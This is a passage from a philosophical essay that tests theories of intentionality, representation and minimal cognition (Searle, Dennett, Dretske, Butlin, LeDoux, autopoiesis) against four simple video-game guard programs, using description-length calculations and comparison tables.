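The philosopher John Searle thought that this approach mistakes a way of speaking for a fact. In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. A thirsty person's desire is about water, and Searle, in passages that Tomasik quotes, calls this intrinsic intentionality. Calling a lawn thirsty is only a metaphor, which he calls as-if intentionality. Searle often criticised McCarthy's thermostat example. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints his story of asking McCarthy which beliefs the thermostat had and getting the list of three in reply.

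Searle's serious example is the network of nerves in the gut, sometimes called a second brain. One can describe it as perceiving and making decisions, but Searle challenges anyone to suppose, in real life, that this is no different from what the brain in the head does. He argues that denying the difference has an absurd result. Everything follows laws of nature, so everything behaves with some regularity, and therefore as if it were following a rule and trying to achieve something. A dropped stone falls a distance of S = ½gt² in t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If there were no difference, we would have to say that the stone wants to reach the centre of the earth and follows this formula to get there.

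Searle also explains why some mechanisms appear to have a purpose. A reflex keeps our view steady when we turn our heads. On Searle's account, evolution kept this reflex because it has that effect, but the eyes don't move in order to steady the view. One could say the same of the Chaser. The guard runs away because the program compares 25 with 30, not in order to survive, and a designer kept that rule because it made for better fights.

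Tomasik responds by accepting the conclusion that Searle considers absurd. He argues that goals are frames that we impose on mechanical systems, and that they fit some systems better than others, so even the stone has goals to a vanishingly small degree. The gut and the brain differ only in complexity, intelligence, robustness and the ability to monitor themselves. Even choosing a college, which is as goal-directed as anything people do, may be a mechanical contest in the brain that the strongest inclination wins. This position is consistent, but it has trouble explaining the observer. Anyone who imposes a frame on a system must already have thoughts about it. If those thoughts are only a frame that someone else imposes, then that person's thoughts require another observer, and so on without end.

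Dennett refuses to say where real belief stops. In a 2009 passage that Tomasik quotes, Dennett moves from clams, whose behaviour is rational given their limited outlook, to trees that grow faster when they sense rivals closing in, and calls the demand for a bright line "ill-motivated". He has a point, since baldness has no exact boundary either, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not, and Searle needs only the clear cases. Refusing to draw a line does not explain what makes a thirsty person different from a dry lawn. Dennett does say that the physical stance is generally the only one available for things that are neither alive nor artefacts, which would exclude the stone. But if usefulness is what counts, it is hard to see why being alive or manufactured should matter. Tomasik points out that "they want to avoid each other" may be an easier way to predict how two electrons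 behave than the equations of physics.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a better answer to the stone example. If we say that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path. Newton's laws give the parabola directly, so the wish adds nothing. Someone can therefore reject Searle's distinction without ascribing wishes to stones. This answers the charge of absurdity but not the rest of Searle's objection, because a description can perfectly predict what the Planner does without showing that the stored position means anything to the Planner.

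### Counting the cost in bits

The answer about the stone compares how much work two descriptions do for their length. Tomasik suggests making such comparisons exact by means of minimum description length, a principle from statistics that favours whichever theory allows the shortest complete account of the data. The intentional stance is then justified if:

length of the theory + length of the data, given the theory < length of the raw data

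Tomasik gives the example of a moose that walks to a river and drinks. The moose could have walked almost anywhere, but if we assume it wants water and knows where the river is, most paths become unlikely. To record its actual path, we then need to note only how it departed from the expected one.

An event with probability p under a theory takes log₂(1/p) bits to record, so likely events take few bits. Suppose a guard on a grid makes ten moves and has four options each time. With no theory, each move has a probability of 1/4 and takes 2 bits, for a total of 20. Now suppose an observer says "it wants to reach that square", and the walls leave exactly one best move at each step. The observer gives the best move a probability of 0.9, to allow for slips, and the guard makes it every time. Each move then takes about 0.152 bits, and all ten take 1.52. Naming the goal, one of 25 squares, takes another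 4.64. This total is 13.84 bits below the original 20, so the stance saves bits overall if describing it takes fewer than 13.84.

Whether it does depends on the language of the description, as Tomasik suspected. In a language with a single short word for "takes the best route to", 13 bits might be enough, but they will not be if the observer has to write out a pathfinding method in full. However, the observer has to write out the method only once, and each further trip of this kind saves another 13.84 bits. If the method took 2,000 bits to describe, the total savings would first exceed that on the 145th trip.

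The Patroller shows a flaw in this test, because a theory that gives it desires and one that doesn't can predict its moves equally well. Starting at (2,2) and heading right, it makes three moves right, four left and three right. "It wants to reach each end of the row in turn" predicts all ten moves, and so does "it keeps going and turns round at walls". If both theories give each move a probability of 0.9, the description lengths, excluding the theories themselves, are as follows.

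| Account of the Patroller | Details to fill in | Ten moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theory | None | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| It wants to reach each end of the row in turn | Two squares, 9.29 bits | 1.52 bits | 10.81 bits |
| It keeps going and turns round at walls | First direction, 2 bits | 1.52 bits | 3.52 bits |

The intentional account may well be shorter than the raw data, but the mechanical rule compresses the moves just as well and needs fewer details. Nearly any regular behaviour is shorter to describe with some theory than with none, so the intentional stance also has to do better than rival theories. Tomasik has the same worry about the moose, because a complete map of the connections in its brain might predict its behaviour so precisely that using the map would give a shorter description in the long run.

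### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues built this competition into their test, in which a triangle moved one square at a time on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The test compares two families of explanation for the triangle's path. A "device" moves according to its last move and whatever is in the square ahead. An "agent" is trying to reach one of the balloons and usually makes a best move towards it. The researchers gave each family a starting probability of one half, then used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to work out which family the path supports. The scores below measure how badly each family predicts the path, so lower is better. They are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

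| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The triangle that turned at walls closely resembles the Patroller. A reactive rule explains its path far better than a desire to avoid walls, though Orseau and colleagues admit that it may be tempting to describe it as having that desire. For the triangle that went straight to the balloon, the gap of 6.85 nats means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. Even the inefficient route to the blue balloon counted as an agent's, because a simple device was unlikely to reach a balloon that was so hard to get to.

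These verdicts depend on which explanations the test includes. When the triangle switched from one balloon to another, the agent family scored 30.30 if it allowed for changes of goal and 92.14 if it did not, against 64.49 for the devices. The choice of devices matters too. If the test counts every possible program as a device, one of those programs is the agent's own method of working out what to do, so treating the agent as a device can never add more than the length of that method to the score. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this effect.

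In these experiments a person could dictate the triangle's moves, so the test can classify the triangle as an agent even when it has no program for seeking anything. The test measures how well a goal explains a path, and that goal may belong to the person moving the triangle, which makes this a strong illustration of Searle's argument.

### When every system fits some goal

Orseau's test lists the goals in advance. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) allow any goal and any beliefs. They represent the goal and beliefs together as an imaginary environment with a hidden signal for success, and ask whether the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of success there. Every system passes this test for some environment, and every deterministic behaviour is the single best one for some environment. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional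 stance 2* (2025), supplies the formal treatment.

The second result makes the Patroller uniquely rational by supposing it believes that any move other than the one it makes would ruin its chances for ever. No observation of the Patroller could refute this. Some set of beliefs and goals therefore always fits a system's behaviour, so finding one is not enough to identify an agent. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an explanation would ever be much use, but they admit that their framework cannot rank it below a more natural one. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on a system's memory and other resources. McCarthy's hope for a single solution, as with a cipher, needs either a restriction of this kind or his preference for short lists of beliefs.

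In this framework, the beliefs one ascribes to a system also depend closely on its goal. Suppose a guard has to catch the player once and cannot tell whether it has already done so. If it has, nothing it does now makes any difference, so it should act as if it hasn't. The beliefs that McGregor and colleagues can always ascribe to an ideally rational system follow Bayes' rule, with the added assumption at every step that the system has not yet succeeded.

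If a program's code is open, we can also test its internal states. Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's internal states are consistent with having beliefs about hidden facts and acting optimally on them. A POMDP is a standard model of decisions under incomplete information. The Planner's stored position could qualify as a belief if we interpret the Planner as a guard that is certain the player stands still when out of sight.

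*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no neutral way to settle whether a system is an agent. It starts from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adjusts what it does in pursuit of that goal. It argues that the observer must make a prior choice to apply each condition. For example, unless we first decide what makes a goal meaningful, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

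Whether there is a goal for which the Learner's behaviour is uniquely the best can depend on where an observer draws the boundary around it. The Learner occasionally tries a random move, and in most games such moves come from a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed calculation whose results look like chance. If the observer counts the generator as part of the guard, the system is deterministic, so such a goal exists by McGregor and colleagues' theorem. There is no such goal if the observer treats the generator's numbers as chance.

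Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose the road as the frame, the speed is a matter of fact. They mention usefulness, in Dennett's sense, as one possible way to choose a frame for agency, and leave open how to defend such a choice. If the purpose is prediction, as with a guard on a known grid, some of their frames are plainly worse than others. For example, supposing that a rock wants to look like a rock does not improve predictions about it.

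### Which guards earn the stance

Treating the Patroller as having beliefs isn't justified, because "it keeps going and turns round at walls" describes everything it does. Talk of what it wants only adds unnecessary detail.

The Chaser is a borderline case. On an open grid, "it wants to catch the player" predicts its moves very well. But when walls block the direct way, the Chaser stands still, whereas a guard that wanted to catch the player would take the detour that the Planner finds. If the stance gives the detour a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other three directions and standing still, each turn of standing still takes 5.32 bits to encode. Ten such turns take 53 bits, more than twice the 23 they take with no theory at all. An observer could make the stance fit by saying that the Chaser wants only to be closer on its very next step, but that just restates the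 Chaser's rule in mental terms. For a player who has never seen the code, the stance is still a good guide on open ground.

The intentional stance is justified for the Planner. It predicts the detour, including the first step away from the player, and it explains the walk to an empty square as the result of a false belief. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, holds that the stance is justified only where no single mechanical explanation unites the behaviour. One mechanism accounts for everything a thermostat does, but an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and physiology is unlikely to reveal what they have in common. By that standard the stance is not justified for the Planner either, because A* is a mechanical rule that accounts for the same moves. But the Planner's mechanism unites its routes because it contains a map, a target and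 a search for the best way from one place to another. Here the mechanical account is a more detailed version of the intentional one, so it is odd to treat the two as rivals.

Predicting the Planner's behavior doesn't settle whether it has beliefs. On Dennett's later view it might have one or two, but he looks for a large number of predictions, and a guard that only walks to places allows few. Searle could accept every prediction and still say that the guard only behaves as if it had beliefs.

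Treating the Learner as having beliefs and goals becomes justified as it trains. At first its table is all zeros and its moves are close to random, so neither a goal nor a simple reactive rule predicts them much better than chance. After training, a mechanical description of it is a list of a hundred numbers, while "it wants to reach that corner" is short and nearly always predicts its moves correctly. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about the policy network of AlphaGo, a go-playing program. The network can play at a high level without looking ahead. A full description of it would be mostly arbitrary-looking numbers, but it is easy to say that it wants to win.

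If the player then moves to a different corner, the Learner keeps going to the old one. We could say that it wants to reach the old corner, or that it wants to catch the player and believes the player is still there. Both descriptions predict the same moves until the numbers in the table change. The first fits the code better, because nothing in the table records where the player is.

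## The view that cognition requires representations with meaning for the system itself

Saying that the Planner "thinks the player is at (4,3)" helps the person watching. Stricter theorists ask whether the two numbers in the Planner's memory represent the player at all and, if so, whether they do so for the Planner itself or only for the people who wrote the game. On the strictest version of this view, a system has cognition only if it has representations whose meaning does not depend on anyone else.

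*Use and usability* (2026) compares how several fields use the word "representation". It starts from a state inside a system that has content, meaning that the state is about something or stands in for it. That something may be part of the surroundings, another internal state or even an imagined unicorn. On the stricter view, the state must also guide action because of what it stands for, and it must be able to be wrong. A puddle is often a sign of rain, but it can't be wrong about rain. If a burst pipe made the puddle, only a person who inferred rain from it would be mistaken.

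### Three requirements

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argued, in an article and later in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), that cognitive processes must involve non-derived, or original, content. They developed this requirement in a dispute over a thought experiment that Andy Clark and David Chalmers published in 1998. Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. *Mill and Mental Phenomena* finds it ironic that attempts to settle where cognition can occur made it more urgent to define what cognition is. The content of the written address is derived, because it depends on people's agreement about what written words mean. Otto's thought of the museum has original content because it doesn't depend on such an agreement. Derived content is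 still real content, unlike the "thirst" of Searle's lawn. Adams and Aizawa left open how much of a cognitive process must have original content, but they thought the process must also work in the right way.

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argues that anyone who calls a state a representation must explain how it serves as one inside the system. He calls this the job description challenge. A state does not qualify just because it responds reliably to one thing and causes another. The firing pin of a gun moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the round, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. A map is a better candidate, because its user works something out on the paper and then acts on the land. Ramsey argued in a 2017 article against making representation part of the definition of cognition, partly because doing so tempts people to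 call almost any internal state a representation. But those who include it in the definition still need a test like his.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux distinguishes cognitive from non-cognitive behaviour by how it is controlled. According to Lundh (2026), in *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, LeDoux's 2023 book holds that a cognitive animal can build mental models of its surroundings from information it represents internally. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt, *Exploring the four realms of existence* (2023), LeDoux more loosely described the signature of the cognitive realm as the control of behaviour by internal representations, or memories. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), LeDoux places reflexes, fixed action patterns and habits below the cognitive realm and non-conscious goal-directed action within it. He assigns conscious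 goal-directed action to a separate conscious realm, which builds on the cognitive one.

Neither version requires the thing represented to be absent, but LeDoux's examples show why absence matters. In *My 3 Greatest Revelations*, LeDoux describes how crows and their relatives remember where and when they stored food and retrieve the older items first. The food is out of sight when the bird chooses, so something inside the bird has to stand in for it. Merely approaching food proves much less, because bacteria do that too, and LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, denies that they do it out of hunger.

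LeDoux's scheme strictly excludes every program because all its realms are biological, but its distinction between kinds of control can still be applied to a video-game guard. The scheme does not cover whether content is original or derived, a question that seldom comes up with animals because nobody programmed them.

Some researchers reject representations and explain cognition through how movement and sensation affect each other. *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* gives two reasons why others are unconvinced. Representations seem necessary to explain how learning can flexibly change the response to a stimulus, and the ability to represent what isn't present is central to human cognition. In the guards, these abilities belong to different programs. The Learner changes its responses, and the Planner keeps track of a player it cannot see.

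### A number that holds the player's position

The Planner's stored position passes several of these tests. It guides the guard's steps, it persists when the player hides, and it is out of date once the player moves from (4,3) to (5,5).

The Planner also does well by LeDoux's criterion, if we ignore the biology. As Lundh reports, LeDoux thinks that animals use spatial maps both when they forage by habit and when they forage with a model, but that the maps are "part of a mental simulation of the possible outcomes" only when they forage with a model. The A* search is comparable because it follows possible routes across the stored map before the guard takes a step. *How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action?* similarly calls an artificial system, reaCog, cognitive because it can plan ahead. ReaCog adds an internal model of the body to a reactive network called Walknet. When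 it has no ready solution to a problem, it tries out new behaviours in simulation before performing them.

Ramsey's challenge is harder to meet with the stored position alone. A number that the program copies from the player's coordinates and later uses to steer the guard could be just a slow relay, like a firing pin that sticks for a few seconds. The map makes it more than a relay, because the search uses squares in memory as stand-ins for squares on the grid and finds from them that the route to the player begins with a step in the opposite direction. The Chaser's reading of the player's coordinates is only a relay, because the Chaser just compares them with its own and steps closer.

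Adams and Aizawa's requirement is the real obstacle. The argument that the Planner's content is derived goes like this:

1. The numbers 4 and 3 mean nothing in themselves. In another program they could be a football score.
2. They stand for the player's position because a programmer decided that they would.
3. Content that depends on someone else's decision in this way is derived.
4. Cognition requires content that is not derived.
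5. So the stored position does not give the Planner cognition.

The second step treats two things the programmer did as one. The programmer named the variable, and that name has no more effect on the guard than the name of the flee state has on the Chaser. The programmer also wrote code that copies the player's coordinates into the variable and uses them as the target of the search. When that code runs, the variable's value changes as the player moves and directs the guard's movement, whatever anyone thinks the value means. The ink in Otto's notebook, by contrast, would mean nothing without readers.

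But a narrower version of the argument still holds, because the code does not determine what would make the stored position wrong. After the player has moved to (5,5), the stored (4,3) is still an accurate record of where the guard last saw the player. It is a mistake only if it is meant to give the player's current position, which is the use the programmer chose for it. A programmer could add a rule that deletes the position when the guard finds the square empty, much as a F.E.A.R. soldier gives up on a stuck door. The guard would then respond to its mistakes, but the programmer would still have set the standard for what counts as a mistake.

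### Dretske's answer for learners

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning could provide such a standard without a designer. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's three conditions:

1. Internal states of some type are correlated with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain kind of behaviour when it is in one of those states.
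3. It learns this partly because the states are correlated with that feature.

Butlin gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system already enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. As the bird explores, it pecks at various things and finds that the pellets taste good. It forms a connection between that visual state and pecking because the state occurs when pellets are present. On Dretske's account, the state now has the function of indicating pellets, without anyone having assigned it that meaning, and the bird in some sense believes that a red pellet is in front of it. If it later pecks at a red bead, the belief is false.

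In the Learner, the closest thing to the bird's visual state is the reading of the guard's own square, which the program uses to select a row of the table. Suppose the player stands in the corner at (5,5). The reading for (4,5) occurs only when the guard is on that square. Over many runs, the guard learns to move right when it has this reading, because that move leads to a catch. If the same reading had often occurred on other squares, the reward would not have built up so reliably on that one move. A programmer made the reading accurate, as evolution did for the bird's eyes, but nobody wrote the rule "at (4,5), go right". The Learner therefore seems to meet all three conditions.

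It is harder to say what the reading has come to mean. It could mean "I am at (4,5)" or "the player is one step to the right". Both were true whenever the guard was rewarded, so learning did not favor one meaning over the other. Once the player leaves, only the first is still true. Philosophers have long had the same problem with frogs, which snap at small dark moving things, because it is unclear whether a frog's visual state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". The Learner's content may be its own, but it is vaguer than the content the programmer gave the Planner.

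Dretske's account fits the hundred numbers in the table less naturally. An entry of nearly 10 guides the guard, and it can be wrong, since it stays high for a while after the player has left. But the bird's visual state was correlated with pellets before learning put it to use, whereas each entry starts at zero and indicates nothing until learning changes it. The entries are more like the new connection in the bird's brain than like its visual state. A defender of the account could still say that, once training has set the entries, the guard relies on them because they correlate with future reward.

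Dretske would not have welcomed this use of the theory. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, arguing that genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning and that nothing artificial could be. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske's 1988 book mentions learning in artificial networks. Dretske's claim also seems wrong about the Learner, whose learning procedure is artificial but whose finished table depends on what happened during its runs.

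Dennett raised a more serious objection when he asked why learning should be able to give a state content if evolution and design cannot. A programmer connected the Planner's stored position to its search because that position corresponds to the player's. This meets Dretske's third condition, except that design takes the place of learning. Butlin first replies that without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that this reply is unsatisfying, and it would certainly not persuade McCarthy, who was willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats. Butlin adds that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew, then accepts Dretske's learning requirement without claiming to have fully justified it.

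### Who chose the reward

The Learner's independence is limited, because a programmer decided that catching the player would earn 10 points. If the programmer had instead rewarded keeping away from the player, the guard would have learned to do that. So whatever the Learner's states mean may still come from the programmer's purposes, though less directly than in the Planner.

The usual reply is that we did not choose our rewards either. Evolution made sugar taste good and burns hurt, and what we learn depends on both. Dennett went further in the 1980s and argued that natural selection designed us much as engineers design a robot, so our mental content is as derived as the robot's. If he is right, a rule that derived content cannot count as cognitive also rules out human cognition, and Adams and Aizawa need a different rule.

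They could answer that natural selection has no intentions, so it gave us no meaning to borrow when it made sugar sweet, while a programmer does mean something by the reward. This difference is real, but it proves less than it seems to. Someone who trains a dog to sit at a whistle chooses both the signal and the treat, and we don't conclude that the dog recognises the whistle only in a borrowed sense. A reward can also produce behaviour that the programmer didn't intend. Suppose a programmer wants the guard to catch the player but mistakenly gives it a point for every turn it spends on a neighbouring square, and nothing for a catch. The guard will learn to hover beside the player, and its states will have acquired their roles from the points, against the programmer's wishes.

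One weakness of the comparison with the dog is that a treat is good for a hungry dog, whoever gives it, while ten points are not good for the guard in any comparable way. The points are just the quantity that the guard's updating formula makes it pursue.

### Programs that discover their own goals

In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (2015), Botelho, Nunes and colleagues argue that events can have meaning for a program itself. They compare programs with simple organisms. A bacterium's behaviour follows from its state and the physical forces acting on it, so it follows rules as much as a program does. If the meaning of a program's behaviour exists only in the observer's head, the same should be true of the bacterium's. Yet creatures for which things do have meaning evolved from simple organisms like that, so following rules cannot be what prevents a program from having meanings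 of its own.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that following rules is enough to prevent a system from having states that mean something to it. It does not show that any existing program has such states. A critic can agree that the bacterium's behaviour means nothing to the bacterium, and ask what changed later to make meaning possible.

Botelho and colleagues answer that a system must see itself as having goals. They built a program that starts with no notion of its goals or abilities and learns about them by observing itself. Its sensors report facts, such as "A is on B", and the actions it performs. From these it works out which set of facts its behaviour seems aimed at and records that set as its goal. It also learns what each action requires and changes, and which facts must come before others for it to succeed. It can then explain an earlier action by how it contributed to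 the goal. They call the result "cold" first-person meaning, which is information about what matters to the system, without feeling. They do not claim to have produced meaning that is felt.

None of the four guards does this. The Planner has a target and the Learner has rewards, but neither has a record that identifies these as what it is trying to achieve.

Recording a goal is not enough for the program to meet Adams and Aizawa's requirement. Botelho and colleagues set aside what symbols refer to and ask only how important things are to the system. But a program can recognise that an event matters to its goal only if its record of the goal already refers to something. The programmers' name for that record, "Goal", cannot give it content. The program also uses the record to interpret its own actions.

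### Learning what an action leads to

Butlin's paper is about agency and explicitly not about representations, but in it Butlin tests Dretske's conditions on real machine-learning systems and finds them too easy to meet. AlexNet, an influential 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned by comparing its answers with the correct labels. Patterns of activity inside it came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, training connected those patterns to the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

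Butlin adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, which is the value an action has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet's answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, but a guard's move determines which square it will move from next, and Q-learning takes this into account. The move just before the catching move earns no reward itself, but its entry still rises because it leads to a square from which the guard can catch the player. Butlin concludes that reinforcement learners like this are agents with goals, in a minimal sense that doesn't require having a goal in mind.

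The Planner fails this test. Butlin considers a nearly identical case, a robot programmed to move efficiently through a particular maze. The robot's moves serve a later result, but it did not learn to make them. On this account, programs that plan with a model supplied by a programmer are not agents, because they have little autonomy.

On this view, a system's history matters as much as its present workings. The Learner becomes an agent gradually as it trains, and it remains one if the programmer then switches learning off. But suppose a programmer works out the same hundred numbers by hand and types them into a new guard. The two guards will make the same moves for the same immediate reasons, yet only the Learner is an agent. Butlin accepts similar results for a system that learns to copy an agent's moves from labelled examples, and for "swampman", a perfect replica of a living person that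 emerges from a swamp by chance. He thinks swampman would not be an agent straight away.

This is hard to accept, especially for anyone who thinks that having a mind depends on what a system does and how it is organised now. It also removes some of the advantage of studying small programs. Someone can read all the code and every number in the table without learning whether the guard has content of its own, because that depends on where the numbers came from.

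### Why the Planner and the Learner come apart

Applying these criteria to the guards, and ignoring LeDoux's restriction to animals, gives the following results.

| Guard | Uses an internal model to choose actions (LeDoux) | Has a state that does a representation's job (Ramsey) | Has a state that gained its role through learning (Dretske) | Learned its actions for what they lead to (Butlin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
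| Patroller | No | No | No | No |
| Chaser | No | No | No | No |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Learner | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

The Patroller and the Chaser fail every test. The Chaser's stored state and hit points affect what it does, but they work as switches whose effects a programmer chose.

LeDoux would probably class the Learner's behaviour as habit, since the Learner keeps heading for the old corner after the reward has gone. Its result on Ramsey's test is less certain because its table mirrors distances to the player. After enough training, the best entry is 10 for a square one step from the player, 9 for two steps and 8.1 for three, so someone who knew the discount could work out the distances from the table. The guard itself only picks the largest of the four entries for its current square and never uses the numbers to work out a route.

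The Planner and the Learner get opposite results because the stricter view combines two conditions that usually go together in animals. The first is that the system uses a state as a stand-in for something, which a programmer can quickly write into a video-game guard. The second is that the state's meaning doesn't come from someone else, which, if Dretske is right, requires a history of learning.

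A small program could meet both. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners that search forward with a model can reasonably be said to act for reasons. Butlin describes R-Max, a method that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to look ahead. On the guard's grid, R-Max would need a table of 100 entries recording where each move leads from each square, and another of 25 recording the reward to expect on each square. To choose a move, it would compare every sequence of moves up to a fixed length. The player can be at most eight steps away on an open grid, so R-Max would have to compare 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences, which any modern computer can do easily.

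Such a guard would find its way to the player using a model that no programmer filled in. Adams and Aizawa could still say that the guard works too differently from a human mind. Others may object that nothing good or bad ever happens to the guard itself, however well it represents the player.

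## The view that only living or self-maintaining systems have cognition

Some biologists and philosophers think that only living or self-maintaining systems have cognition. On their view, information can matter only to a system that has to keep itself going. A bacterium that keeps swimming away from food will starve and cease to exist, but nothing comparable happens to a video-game guard that walks to an empty square.

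The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave this view its broadest form. They described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing, because they continually make their own parts and boundary. A cell's membrane, for example, maintains the chemical concentrations needed for reactions that help produce the membrane. Dodig-Crnkovic (2014), in *Modeling Life as Cognitive Info-Computation*, quotes Maturana's conclusion that "living as a process is a process of cognition", whether or not the organism has a nervous system.

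Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, explains that for Maturana and Varela, a system "knows" something in its surroundings if it changes in response to that thing and survives the change. The system's cognitive domain is the set of all interactions it can survive. Beer admits that this is an unusual use of "cognitive" and that "domain of interactions" would be a more neutral name.

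However, this definition faces the objection that it covers too much, as do the broadest information-processing definitions. Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken argue in *Principles of Minimal Cognition* (2006) that the theory cannot distinguish a rabbit's cognitive processes from a carrot's. Later writers have therefore kept the link with survival but added more specific requirements.

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed one such definition. As Bourgine (2010) words it, a system is cognitive if and only if its sensory inputs trigger actions in a specific way, "so as to satisfy a viability constraint", which is a limit the system must stay within to survive. Bourgine concludes that neither self-production nor cognition requires the other, so the Chaser could be cognitive without producing itself. Low hit points trigger its retreat, and the retreat helps to keep them above zero. If zero hit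 points is a genuine limit on the guard's survival, the Chaser has cognition on this definition.

### How a bacterium finds food

Van Duijn and colleagues look for the simplest kind of cognition in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacterium steers towards useful chemicals and away from harmful ones, a behaviour called chemotaxis. It is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends, so it compares the current concentration with the recent one.

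The bacterium "runs" in one direction for up to a few seconds when its six or so flagella, which work like propellers, turn anticlockwise. When they turn clockwise, it "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second and ends up facing, on average, 60 degrees away from its old direction. In water with nothing to attract or repel it, the bacterium alternates between runs and tumbles and wanders at random.

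About 8,000 receptors on its surface change this pattern through two chains of reactions:

1. A fast chain, working in milliseconds, connects the receptors to the flagella. Repellents make a protein called CheA pick up a phosphate group and pass it to another protein, CheY. The altered CheY binds to the switch on the flagella and makes a tumble more likely. Attractants lower the amount of altered CheY, so the bacterium tumbles less and runs for longer.
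2. A slow chain, working over seconds to minutes, adjusts the receptors. While attractants occupy them, one protein attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, and another removes them. The number of tags reflects how much attractant there was a few seconds ago.

Together, the two chains make the bacterium respond to changes in concentration rather than to the concentration itself. It keeps going while conditions improve and soon tries another direction if they worsen. Once it reaches a good spot where the concentration is steady, it returns to its ordinary mixture of runs and tumbles.

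Van Duijn and colleagues contrast this with another *E. coli* response. When glucose is scarce and lactose is plentiful, the bacterium switches on genes that let it digest lactose. That is also useful, but it only changes the bacterium's own chemistry, while chemotaxis moves the whole bacterium to a place where its chemistry will work better. They call chemotaxis sensorimotor coordination, meaning that sensing and moving continually guide each other, and they identify such coordination with minimal cognition.

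A programmer could easily write a guard that hunts in the same way. It would store its previous distance from the player, keep going while the distance shrank and pick a random direction whenever it grew. The stored distance would serve the same function as the bacterium's methyl groups. But the guard would not have minimal cognition according to van Duijn and colleagues, because they also require the coordination to belong to a self-producing body. Unlike the bacterium, the guard has no metabolism for its search to supply.

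This extra requirement is slightly at odds with the rest of their argument. They deny that cognition needs nerve tissue, because that would make brain matter a "magical substance" when its function is what counts. Someone who thinks the guard has cognition can raise the same objection to requiring metabolism. Their best defence of the requirement is that metabolism is a form of organisation, not a substance, and that it gives the search a purpose that does not come from a programmer.

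### A mind with a life of its own

Barandiaran and Moreno, in *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, explain where such a purpose could come from. A thermostat or a target-seeking missile adjusts its behaviour to reach a goal, but someone else set that goal, and the device would be the same device with a different one. A cell, by contrast, works to maintain the state that allows it to exist. Following Ezequiel Di Paolo, they add that a system must also actively counter threats to its survival before things can have meaning for it.

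But they don't think that this is enough for cognition. A person can fail at a mental task in perfect health, and the opposite of cognition is something like a coma or a collapse of coherent behaviour, not death. Their example is a dog called Coggy that barks at its owner, Phil, because he smells different today. Barking at him does nothing obvious for the dog's survival. They suggest that the dog is defending its settled way of recognising Phil.

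Barandiaran and Moreno hypothesise that cognition begins when a nervous system has a self-maintaining web of habits, and its activity is regulated mainly by the need to preserve that web and not just the body. Each habit is a pattern of activity that produces some behaviour, and it lasts only as long as the behaviour keeps having the expected results and the other habits support it. Barandiaran and Moreno say that nobody has yet studied the overall organisation of brain activity on the scale needed to test the hypothesis. They don't think neurons themselves are special, so a machine with the right organisation might also have cognition.

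Of the four guards, the Learner comes closest to maintaining itself. Its table entry for moving right from (4,5) stays near 10 only while that move keeps catching the player in the corner, so in a limited sense the behaviour sustains the habit behind it. But if the guard never visits (4,5) again, the entry keeps its value for ever, because a number in memory needs no activity to preserve it. The program also does nothing to keep the table intact.

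### Four criteria from fungi

The most recent attempt to say what minimal cognition requires comes from a study of fungi. Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, proposes four criteria and counts a system as minimally cognitive if it meets them all:

1. It uses feedback to regulate its behaviour when its surroundings disturb it.
2. It maintains the internal conditions it needs to stay viable.
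3. Its past interactions with its surroundings change its structure or behaviour.
4. It can change over several time scales in ways that help it to anticipate the future.

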